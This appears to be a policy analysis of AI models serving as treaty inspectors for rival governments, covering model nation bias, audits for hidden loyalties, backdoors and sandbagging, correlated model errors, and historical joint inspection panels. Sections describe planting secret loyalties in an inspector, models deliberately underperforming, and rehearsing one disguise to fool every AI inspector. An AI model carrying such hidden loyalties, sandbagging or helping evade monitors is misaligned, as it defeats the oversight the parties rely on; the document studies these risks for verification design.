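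In the closest experiment, *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios describing violations of international law, such as war crimes or aggression, and swapped the names of the aggressor and the target while keeping everything else the same. Seven models from the US, Europe and China then classified each act under international law, rated its severity, and argued for each side. Another AI model compared the paired answers and scored, from 0 to 15, how unevenly they treated the two countries.

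All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional or uncontested ones. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma to 2.11 for one version of Alibaba's Qwen. Some of the inconsistency occurred because a model refused the task, or denied that the events could have happened, for only one of the two countries. An inspector that did this would reject good evidence against a country it favoured.

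But Abboud and colleagues told the models what had happened, whereas an inspector has to work it out from the records. The models' language and how they assigned responsibility accounted for most of the extra unevenness. A model could describe A's conduct more gently and still flag it.

An inspector's slant probably has little effect on a calculation, because the chip-hours in a log add up to the same total whichever party's inspector adds them. Slant can more easily influence a judgement about whether 400 short experiments formed a banned programme, because the inspector has to decide how far to trust A's stated purpose for them.

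Tests that swap countries also assume that an unbiased model would treat every country alike. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) rejects this assumption for international relations because countries do behave differently. It defines bias as the distance between a country's actual characteristics and the model's perception of them. By that definition, an inspector that became more suspicious of A after three proven violations might be accurate rather than biased.

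An inspection could count A's history twice. If the parties already used it to choose *k*, each inspector should report only what the new evidence shows. The parties would also have to agree on A's actual record, which A and B probably describe very differently.

### How often auditors find hidden behaviour

Auditors can measure slant by asking many questions, because it affects many answers. Planted behaviour is harder to find because it may appear only in the few situations that matter to the supplier. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) traces this research to the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden triggers and found that later safety training did not reliably remove the triggered behaviour. Some of the same researchers then detected such models with simple measurements of their internal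 activity, but it remains unclear whether these measurements would work on a model trained to evade them.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game". They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded.

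*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and denies it when asked. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate a wide variety of test prompts. On the hardest group of models to audit, its success rate averaged only 22.2% across all the tools. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped with some models, but overall they did worse than the best tools that only fed it text.

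One hidden behaviour closely resembles that of a loyal inspector. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company where some of the paper's authors work, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When the agent used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. So an audit that fails with one method may succeed with another, and B should not take a few clean interviews as proof that an inspector is honest.

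B would have one advantage over these auditors, because it already knows whom A's inspector would favour. Lamerton and Roger measured how much this knowledge helps. They trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in certain conversations by encouraging users to take extreme and harmful actions. Auditors using five text-based techniques detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or even when they knew when it would appear. Once they knew which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, but no technique succeeded in more than 3.3% on some other versions.

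These rates are low, but an auditor can try many times. The techniques also produced no false detections on the untrained versions of the models. Twenty independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success at a rate of 17% per attempt, but only a 49% chance at 3.3%. Repeated attempts may be less independent than this calculation assumes.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read samples of training conversations and marked the most suspicious ones. In the data sets that mixed planted and ordinary material, between a third and 71% of the conversations with the highest suspicion rating were planted. The samples were small, but even one confirmed example would justify an investigation. In a joint inspection, though, A would choose which data to show. B would need proof that A had trained on all of that data and nothing else, which is probably harder to get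 than the data.

### Auditing an inspector that stays silent

An inspector that misses A's violations may be hiding its ability or may be bad at the job. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations studied a similar problem, models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities, and another team had 160 hours of work to identify those two.

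The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities and wrongly flagged all three that were not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full abilities of both hiding models, but it sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

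The false accusations matter as much as the missed model. If B's auditors performed like this team, they would often declare an honest inspector hostile, and A could reasonably reject their findings. The parties would then be arguing about the inspector instead of what happened in the data centre. The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, too few to give a reliable error rate, and the innocent models had odd habits designed to mislead the auditors. Still, a hostile government would also have a motive to confuse the auditors.

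*AuditBench* is less informative about this risk because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour. Its success rates therefore do not show how often the same agent would accuse an honest model. The agent and the models it examined were also well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Better auditors might find more, but a government could build a more sophisticated inspector than the researchers did.

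Limited access would be another obstacle. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that outside auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release, so they can enter text and read the answers but cannot examine the model's internal workings. Rivals would probably grant each other even less access. If A gave B its inspector's weights, B could look for hidden loyalty, but it could also look for inputs that the inspector overlooks and use them when A's inspector examined B. Each side would therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse the access that would make an audit more convincing.

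### Reading an unclear rule in the supplier's favour

A can also favour itself without hiding anything if the agreement leaves an important term undefined. Suppose the agreement caps the size of a "training run", and A's laboratories usually train a model in several stages, with a pause after each. A's inspector counts each stage as a separate run and finds them all below the cap. B's inspector counts the stages as one run and finds a violation. Both inspectors have read the logs correctly and can report their findings honestly.

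Abboud and colleagues looked for inconsistent use of legal standards, such as applying a strict definition to one country and a loose one to another. Swapping the countries' names can expose this. But A's inspector might count each training stage separately for every country, which would still favour A if only A's laboratories train in stages. A swap test would not detect this bias because the inspector applies the same rule to both countries.

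Examining the model's weights would not settle the matter either. It might show that A had taught the inspector to count stages separately, but A would admit that, and the two parties would still dispute what the agreement means. A neutral inspector could break the tie, but its supplier would then be deciding a legal question that A and B had left open, perhaps deliberately.

The parties could reveal some of these differences before an inspection by giving all the inspectors the same invented cases and comparing their answers. This would work for differences that someone had thought to test. But a government that expected to benefit from an unclear term would have little reason to suggest a case that exposed the ambiguity.

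### How little bias a supplier needs

An inspector can favor its supplier without denying obvious violations. Suppose that 60% of A's violations are clear and every honest inspector flags them. The other 40% are close cases, and each honest inspector flags 75% of those. An honest inspector then catches 60% + 0.4 × 75% = 90% of violations, the same rate as before. The table shows what happens if A's inspector is biased while B's and the neutral one are honest, assuming that the inspectors err independently within each group of cases.

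| A's inspector | Violations it flags | Violations caught by majority rule | Violations caught by unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 93.8% | 76.9% |
| Never flags a close case | 60% | 82.5% | 60% |
| Never flags anything | 0% | 82.5% | 0% |

Under majority rule, an inspector that stays silent only in close cases protects A just as well as one that never flags anything. The other two inspectors report every clear violation, so A gains nothing if its own inspector denies one, and the denial would make that inspector look dishonest. If findings must be unanimous, A has a stronger reason to have its inspector deny clear violations, because one vote can block a finding.

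B would struggle to notice this bias from ordinary inspections. In 10,000 cases with 10 violations, an honest inspector flags about 109 cases, including false alarms. One that ignores close violations but has the same false alarm rate flags about 106, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Test cases with known answers would help. Even a few would expose an inspector that ignored every close violation, so A might choose a smaller bias and have its inspector flag half of them, where an honest one would flag three quarters. If B prepared 25 close violations and set the test so that flagging 14 or fewer counted as failure, the biased inspector would fail about 79% of the time and an honest one only 3% of the time. But the test works only if the inspector behaves as it would in a real inspection, and planted behaviour might prevent that. It also needs cases whose correct answer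 both sides accept, and those are scarce where the rule is unclear.

### Why a vote against interest counts for more

B may never find out whether A's inspector is biased, but the direction of a vote can help B decide how much weight to give it. An inspector biased toward A would not flag A, so a flag against A from A's own inspector suggests that it is judging the evidence honestly. If B's inspector flags A, it could be either honest or biased against A.

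Suppose there is a probability *w* that an inspector is hostile and always votes in its supplier's interest. If A's inspector flags a violation, the odds of a violation rise by a factor of

(1 − *w*)*d* ÷ (1 − *w*)*f* = *d* ÷ *f*,

which is still 90 at the error rates used earlier. The suspicion cancels out. For a flag from B's inspector, the factor is

(*w* + (1 − *w*)*d*) ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)*f*),

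which falls quickly as *w* rises. The same reasoning applies to votes not to flag, where B's inspector is the one voting against its supplier's interest.

| Vote in an inspection of A | Certainly honest | 5% chance of hostility | 20% chance of hostility | 50% chance of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's inspector flags | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B's inspector flags | 90 | 15 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| B's inspector does not flag | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
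| A's inspector does not flag | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Each number is the factor by which the vote multiplies the odds of a violation, so a number near 1 means the vote is weak evidence. Even a 5% chance that B's inspector is hostile removes most of the evidential value of its accusation, because honest inspectors flag compliant cases so rarely that most false flags would come from hostile ones.

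This affects how the parties should interpret a split among the inspectors. Suppose that a trusted neutral inspector flags a case, that each rival's inspector has a 20% chance of being hostile, and that one case in 1,000 is a violation. The probability of a violation is 45% if A's inspector also flags the case and B's does not, but 10% if B's flags it and A's does not. Majority rule reports a violation in both situations because two of the three inspectors flagged the case.

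The argument depends on the supplier's interest, which may not match the model's slant. When Chupilkin asked DeepSeek to explain its scores, DeepSeek marked down policies that China supported. A Chinese inspector with the same slant might flag China too readily, even though its supplier would prefer no flag. If its false alarm rate for Chinese cases were 5% instead of 1%, its flag would multiply the odds by 18 instead of 90, and the 45% in the example would fall to 14%.

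A supplier's interest can also be more complicated than protecting its own country. A government might welcome a finding against a company it wants to discipline, or let its inspector report a trivial breach to make the inspector's later silence more believable. And if the parties gave extra weight to A's inspector when it flagged A, B would have more reason to tamper with that inspector, since its flag would be the most convincing evidence B could have against A.

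## Whether inspectors built by different parties make different mistakes

Country B may never find out whether A has planted a bias in its inspector, but B can at least expect its own inspector not to have the same one. Honest inspectors built by different parties also seem likely to overlook different violations and so correct each other. The error rates calculated earlier depended on this, because they assumed that honest inspectors err independently. Engineers have worked with both ideas for decades, and the evidence for the first is much better.

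### Planted faults and separate suppliers

*N-Variant Systems*, a 2006 software security project that Cankaya cites as a precedent, runs several versions of one program on the same input and withholds the output until they agree. The designers make the versions differ in ways meant to counter particular attacks. For example, they can place each version's data at different memory addresses, so an attack that relies on an exact address works on only one version. An attacker would need a single input that defeats every version. The protection covers only the kinds of attack the designers anticipated, and it requires the component that compares the outputs to be trustworthy.

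SAFER PATH, another of Cankaya's precedents, applies the idea to processors that may contain sabotaged circuits. A small trusted computer supervises a program as it runs across untrusted commercial processors. Security depends on the processors being physically different, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one programmable chip. It therefore demonstrated the architecture but did not test whether chips from different makers have different faults.

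Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a cryptographic device called Myst from 120 commercial security chips. No chip holds a whole secret key. Each chip in a group generates its own share, and nobody can reconstruct the key without all the shares. The key therefore stays secret if at least one chip in the group is uncompromised, even if nobody knows which one. It also stays secret if every chip is compromised, provided the attackers do not all collude. If each of *k* makers independently has a probability *e* of supplying a bad chip, the group is secure with probability 1 − *e*^*k*, which is 99.9% for three makers and *e* = 10%.

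Rival governments meet the condition about collusion unusually well, since A and B have little reason to conspire with each other. But their rivalry protects secret keys better than it protects inspectors' verdicts, because a key stays safe if even one honest chip withholds its share, while two inspectors on a panel of three can outvote an honest third.

Wheeler used a second supplier to check the first. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to certain programs, including new copies of itself, so its source code looks clean. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack. In the simplest case it works as follows:

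1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a trusted compiler from another maker.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 will differ internally from the suspect compiler, because two makers' compilers translate code differently. But it should behave the same way, so step 2 should produce an identical file. The second compiler can have its own faults, as long as none affects this compilation the way the suspected backdoor would.

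Language models have no equivalent test. Two honest laboratories that train inspectors separately will get models that behave differently, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either laboratory cheated. B could try to repeat A's training run and compare the weights, but an exact match would show only that A had disclosed its real training data, which might itself contain the bias.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

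None of these methods helps when all the makers make the same honest mistake. Engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the technique's assumption that programs developed independently also fail independently.

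Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version of the same program, and every version went through a million tests. The versions were reliable individually, failing about 0.07% of the tests on average. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, far more than expected if they failed independently, and on a few tests as many as eight failed together. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the study's conclusion that the assumption of independent failures has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

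Voting still reduced failures. When Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes, a majority vote failed on about 0.004% of tests, roughly 19 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had advised engineers to use the method with care and to allow for shared errors when estimating its reliability, but had not told them to abandon it.

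N-version programming remained rare partly because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun to experiment with them. Rivals could also add inspectors cheaply, for example by running one model several times, but those inspectors would probably share most of their mistakes.

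### What correlation does to two inspectors

Suppose each of two inspectors misses a violation with probability *m*, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, one inspector's miss tells B nothing about the other's. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same violations. The probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, so the share of violations that both inspectors miss rises from 1% at *r* = 0 to 3.7% at *r* = 0.3. The same formula gives the probability that both wrongly flag a compliant case. The table assumes 90% detection, 1% false alarms and the same correlation for both kinds of error, although in practice the two correlations could differ.

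| Correlation *r* | Both miss a violation | Caught, any-flag | Caught, unanimity | Wrongly reported, any-flag | Wrongly reported, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 81% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 96.3% | 83.7% | 1.69% | 0.31% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 1.44% | 0.56% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% |

Parties would choose the any-flag rule to avoid missing violations, but a correlation of 0.3 between the inspectors' errors makes it miss nearly four times as many as it would if their errors were independent. They would choose unanimity to avoid false accusations, but the same correlation raises those from 1 to 31 in 9,990 compliant cases. Correlation also reduces false accusations under the any-flag rule and missed violations under unanimity, because inspectors that err together also agree more often when they are right. At a correlation of 1, both rules perform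 like a single inspector.

### How similar the mistakes of language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

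An inspector usually has only two answers, "violation" and "no violation", so two inspectors that are both wrong always agree. What matters for an inspection is how often they are wrong on the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that also takes this into account. Called CAPA, it has the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

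For example, two inspectors that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases if their errors were independent, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91% of cases, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. For inspectors with two possible answers and equal error rates, κ equals *r*. CAPA can also use the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

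Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for shared developers and designs, so this is probably a real problem for inspections. Each rival will want to supply the best inspector it can build, and those two inspectors may make more similar mistakes than two mediocre ones would.

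Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If A's staff used an AI model to write a misleading research report, an inspector similar to that model might rate the report as more convincing than it should.

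### Measurements from 2026 with US and Chinese models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The models read pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Pairs of models from different developers averaged 0.389, only slightly below the 0.436 for pairs from the same developer. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different developers. One of these paired DeepSeek with a model from the French company Mistral and had a correlation of 0.56.

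Kohli grouped pairs of models by developer, not by country, but the results for individual models do not suggest that Chinese origin reliably adds independence. Removing DeepSeek made the panel's errors slightly more independent, while removing Qwen made them slightly less independent.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each question, and people often disagreed. Ambiguous questions don't seem to explain all of the models' shared errors, though, because the errors still had a correlation of about 0.3 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall correlation to 0.46, so written reasoning may not make inspectors more independent.

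Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers to 400 prompts, and each was right 91–93% of the time, close to the accuracy assumed for inspectors here. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. All three models come from US companies.

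In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models from nine families, including models from several Chinese developers. The average error correlation between models from different families was 0.38 on hard questions and 0.46 on an easier mixture, compared with 0.40 and 0.53 for models within a family. Using a different developer therefore reduced the correlation only slightly.

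Studies of numerical estimates also found strong correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of unknown quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model, so another maker's model is a better second inspector than another copy of one's own.

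| Study | Models compared | Task | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine US, Chinese and French models | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading US models | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 |
| Chen | Different families among 15 US, Chinese and French models | Hard multiple-choice questions | 0.38 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three US models | Forecasting | 0.77 |
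| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Different small models | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 |

The last two rows measure the size and direction of numerical errors, so they do not fit directly into the formula for yes-or-no votes. None of the tasks involved searching a data centre's logs for violations, so the correlation for that task could be higher or lower. Still, *r* = 0 would be surprising, and 0.3 looks like a cautious guess.

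A test of legal knowledge is closer to interpreting a treaty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If A and B disputed an unclear clause, a majority of inspectors could choose the same plausible misreading.

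### Why separately built models err together

Common training data is the most obvious explanation for shared mistakes. Developers collect much of the same public text, with the same errors and gaps, and may buy similar examples from specialists. There are also few real records of AI treaty violations to train inspectors on. If the suppliers all used the same published examples of cheating, their inspectors would probably all struggle to detect methods that nobody had published.

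Two models may also share mistakes because one was trained on the other's answers, a practice called distillation. If the US accusations of large-scale copying by Chinese companies are true, some Chinese inspectors could share blind spots with the American models they are supposed to check. Copying could also spread a planted fault if the copied answers contained enough signs of it.

Outsiders may find such links hard to detect. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A common component or copied training data could explain this, but the study does not establish either. B could run the same comparison on a set of inspectors before accepting them, without access to their weights.

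Similar methods may also lead inspectors to make the same mistakes. Most developers use related model designs and then train their models to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 8 percentage points more often if they shared a basic design, and 2 to 7 points more often if they came from the same company. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models trained to follow instructions, though their preliminary analysis suggested that a different design might not be enough to restore variety.

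Researchers have not worked out how much each cause contributes. When Hossain and colleagues applied one common method of preference training to three small models, the correlation of their errors fell slightly instead of rising. Adjusting for the difficulty of each question, as measured by weaker models, barely changed the correlation between leading models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists overly literal reading, unwritten conventions and shared training as possible reasons but could not separate their effects. Literal reading would be a serious fault in an inspector, since A could comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

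Models of unequal strength gave the most promising result for variety. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, but the small models made many more errors. A mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. A government that adds inspectors to get independent errors could therefore end up with weaker inspectors outvoting better ones.

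### Why three inspectors need another measurement

For three or more inspectors, the correlation between pairs does not determine how often they all fail. If three inspectors each miss 10% of violations and the misses of every pair have a correlation of 0.3, a majority vote could miss anywhere from 3.7% of violations to 11.1%, which is worse than one inspector alone. The rate is lowest when every violation missed by two inspectors is also missed by the third, and highest when no violation is missed by all three.

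Chen proves the general point and also measures how often models fail together. In a larger test, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted 2.1%. The count is small, so the true rate is uncertain, but the gap also appeared in harder mathematics and in programming.

The format of the question also mattered. Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions both as multiple choice and as free response. For every question, at least one model was right in the multiple-choice version, but all the models failed 10 of the free-response versions. A large panel that has options to choose from will often include a lucky guess. Inspectors casting yes-or-no votes might not benefit from such luck, because those that notice nothing suspicious all vote not to flag instead of guessing at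 random.

Chen describes shared failures with a simple model in which some cases fool every inspector and errors on the remaining cases are independent. Under this model, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 3.3% of violations are missed by all three inspectors and about 0.3% of compliant cases are wrongly flagged by all three. The table applies the model to the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 10 violations.

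| Rule | Violations caught, independent errors | Violations caught, *r* = 0.3 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag (*k* = 1) | 99.9% | 96.7% | 297 | 238 |
| Majority (*k* = 2) | 97.2% | 95.4% | 3 | 32 |
| Unanimity (*k* = 3) | 72.9% | 77.8% | 0.01 | 30 |

Majority rule still catches most violations, but it raises ten times as many false alarms. Unanimity loses almost all of its advantage, since it now produces about as many false accusations against A as majority rule does and catches far fewer violations. Only about 20% of unanimous reports would be correct with a correlation of 0.3, compared with 99.9% if errors were independent, so a unanimous flag would justify a closer look at A but not a public accusation.

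Kohli's panel shows the same weakness in practice. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent models with the same error rates would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Adding more models did little, because a panel with an average correlation *r* carries about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2, and no number of additional models with the same correlation could raise the total above 2.6. Hossain and colleagues warn that this figure summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

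### One disguise that fools every inspector

These averages apply only if violations turn up at random, but A decides how to hide its violations and will choose the disguise most likely to work. If 3.3% of possible violations fool all three inspectors, A's best plan is to make every violation resemble those. The panel's 95% detection rate would then be a poor guide to how many of A's violations it would catch.

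A disguise has to fool the same number of inspectors as the number of hostile inspectors needed to veto a finding. On a panel of three, that is one under unanimity, two under majority rule and all three under the any-flag rule. If A's own inspector never flags A, A needs to fool one fewer, which means none under unanimity, one under majority rule and two under the any-flag rule.

If the inspectors had unrelated weaknesses, A would need a separate trick for each one it had to fool, and the tricks would have to work together in the same record. Text that makes one inspector overlook a training run might look suspicious to another. If the inspectors shared a weakness, the same plausible research report or hidden instruction could fool them all.

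A can also rehearse. It has an honest copy of its own inspector and can test disguises on that copy privately until one works. Given that A's model misses a violation, the probability that B's also misses it is

*m* + *r*(1 − *m*) = 0.1 + 0.9*r*.

If the two models' errors were independent, A would learn nothing about B's model by practicing on its own, and B's inspector would still miss only 10% of the disguised violations. It would miss 37% at *r* = 0.3 and 60% at *r* = 0.56. A could improve its odds further by testing each disguise on a second model, such as a commercial one related to an inspector on the panel. In the example with *r* = 0.3, a violation that two inspectors miss has an 88% chance of getting past the third.

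More random checks would not solve the problem, because sampling works only if inspectors can recognise a misreported record. If the same disguise works on every such record, the inspectors can read thousands and still find nothing. They would be more likely to catch A if its disguise left traces in something they calculate, such as a hash or a repeated computation.

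## What happened when both sides named the inspectors or judges

Rivals have often named the human members of a joint panel, but none have yet supplied AI inspectors to one. Most of these panels supervised ceasefires between governments that expected each other to cheat. Tribunals that settle disputes between investors and states have a similar structure. The panels differed mainly in whether they had a neutral member and how many votes they needed for a finding.

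| Panel | Members | Votes needed for a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, Korea, 1953 | Two countries chosen by each side | In practice, votes from both sides' nominees |
| Mixed Armistice Commissions, Israel and its neighbours, 1949 | Equal delegations and a UN chairman | A majority, if unanimity failed |
| International Commission in Vietnam, 1954 | India, Canada and Poland | A majority, but unanimity on the gravest matters |
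| International Commission in Vietnam, 1973 | Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland | Unanimity |
| Soviet "troika" for a nuclear test ban, proposed in 1961 | One Western, one communist and one neutral administrator | Unanimity |
| Investment arbitration tribunals | One arbitrator named by each party, and a president | A majority |

### Korea: four neutral countries and no referee

The Korean armistice of July 1953 banned both sides from bringing in reinforcements or additional weapons. They could still replace soldiers one for one and worn-out weapons piece for piece, so inspectors had to check what arrived. The US-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as inspectors, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in the war, even if it was a close ally of one side.

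The commission had 20 inspection teams of four officers each, half from each side's nominees. Ten teams were stationed at ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. The other ten were mobile and could investigate suspected violations elsewhere. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes two investigations from 1953 that ended without a joint report.

In August, North Korea and China asked for a mobile team to visit three prison camps in the South, where they alleged that the UN Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross. The team went, but the commission could not agree on what the team had found.

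In October, the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield in the North because it had intelligence that North Korea had brought in jet fighters in containers after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how this could have been possible, refused to send a team, and later complained of a formal mistake in the request. When a team finally reached the airfield, it found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the aviation log to check whether the fighters had been there since the war, but the base commander refused to show it. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it.

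A fifth, neutral member could have broken the tie over sending the team and so shortened the delay. But that member would have had no better evidence about the aircraft, because nobody outside the base had seen the log.

The teams at the northern ports had little to inspect. At the station in Manpo they checked about four trains a week, with two hours' notice and without original documents. Their results always matched North Korea's reports exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited the station at Sinuiju with a party of about 30 and saw many boxes of apples. He thought effective control would take at least a hundred or so inspection sites instead of five.

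The armistice gave the inspectors complete freedom of movement to, from and within the Demilitarised Zone between the two armies (The World and Japan Database, 1953). At the ports, where new weapons were supposed to arrive, they could move only within areas and along routes marked on a map. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote that there was strong evidence that North Korea imported aircraft through other places. He also accused the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations of regularly vetoing inspections in the North. Lee had worked for one of the parties, but Jonsson reports that scholars agree that the commission could not carry out proper inspections in the North.

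The South was more open at first, but from April 1954 it also stopped showing original documents and allowed inspections of troop rotations only on application. Sweden complained to the UN that year that nobody had carried out any control in North Korea "for many months", according to a 1956 newspaper comment, *Arms Inspection In Korea* (Papers Past).

The UN Command suspended the inspections on 31 May 1956, and all the teams had left the ports by 12 June. It blamed North Korean violations and the Polish and Czechoslovak members, and did not mention the restrictions in the South. A year later it also suspended the ban on new weapons. The South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young argues that the Americans ended the inspections to prepare for more modern weapons, including missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. The deadlock was real, but the Americans may also have used it as an excuse to end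 the inspections.

Jonsson notes that US officials easily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile countries, but found it harder to prove that North Korea and China had broken the armistice. The commission existed to provide that proof and had produced none. It survived as a small delegation at the border, which both Koreas wanted to keep after 1957. In 1970 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the commission had lost its function when the inspections stopped.

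### The Arab–Israeli commissions and their UN chairmen

Israel's 1949 armistice agreements with Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria each set up a Mixed Armistice Commission to investigate complaints. Each party had three delegates on the Egyptian and Lebanese commissions and two on the Jordanian and Syrian ones. A senior officer of the UN Truce Supervision Organization chaired each commission and had a vote.

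Under the agreement with Egypt, decisions were to be unanimous where possible, and otherwise by a majority of the members present and voting. When each delegation voted for its own side, the chairman decided the case, as the neutral inspector does between two hostile ones.

This rule sometimes produced findings. In October 1953, after Israeli troops had killed dozens of villagers in Qibya, the Israel-Jordan commission condemned Israel by majority vote. But in March 1954 gunmen killed 11 people on a bus at Scorpion's Pass in the Negev desert, and Israel asked the same commission to blame Jordan. The American chairman, Elmo Hutchison, abstained because he thought the evidence did not show who the killers were. The motion failed, and Israel left the commission.

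Hutchison's abstention may have been the right response to weak evidence, but the two delegations' votes cancelled each other out, so for Israel it had the same effect as a vote against the motion. A neutral member in this position decides the case even by abstaining.

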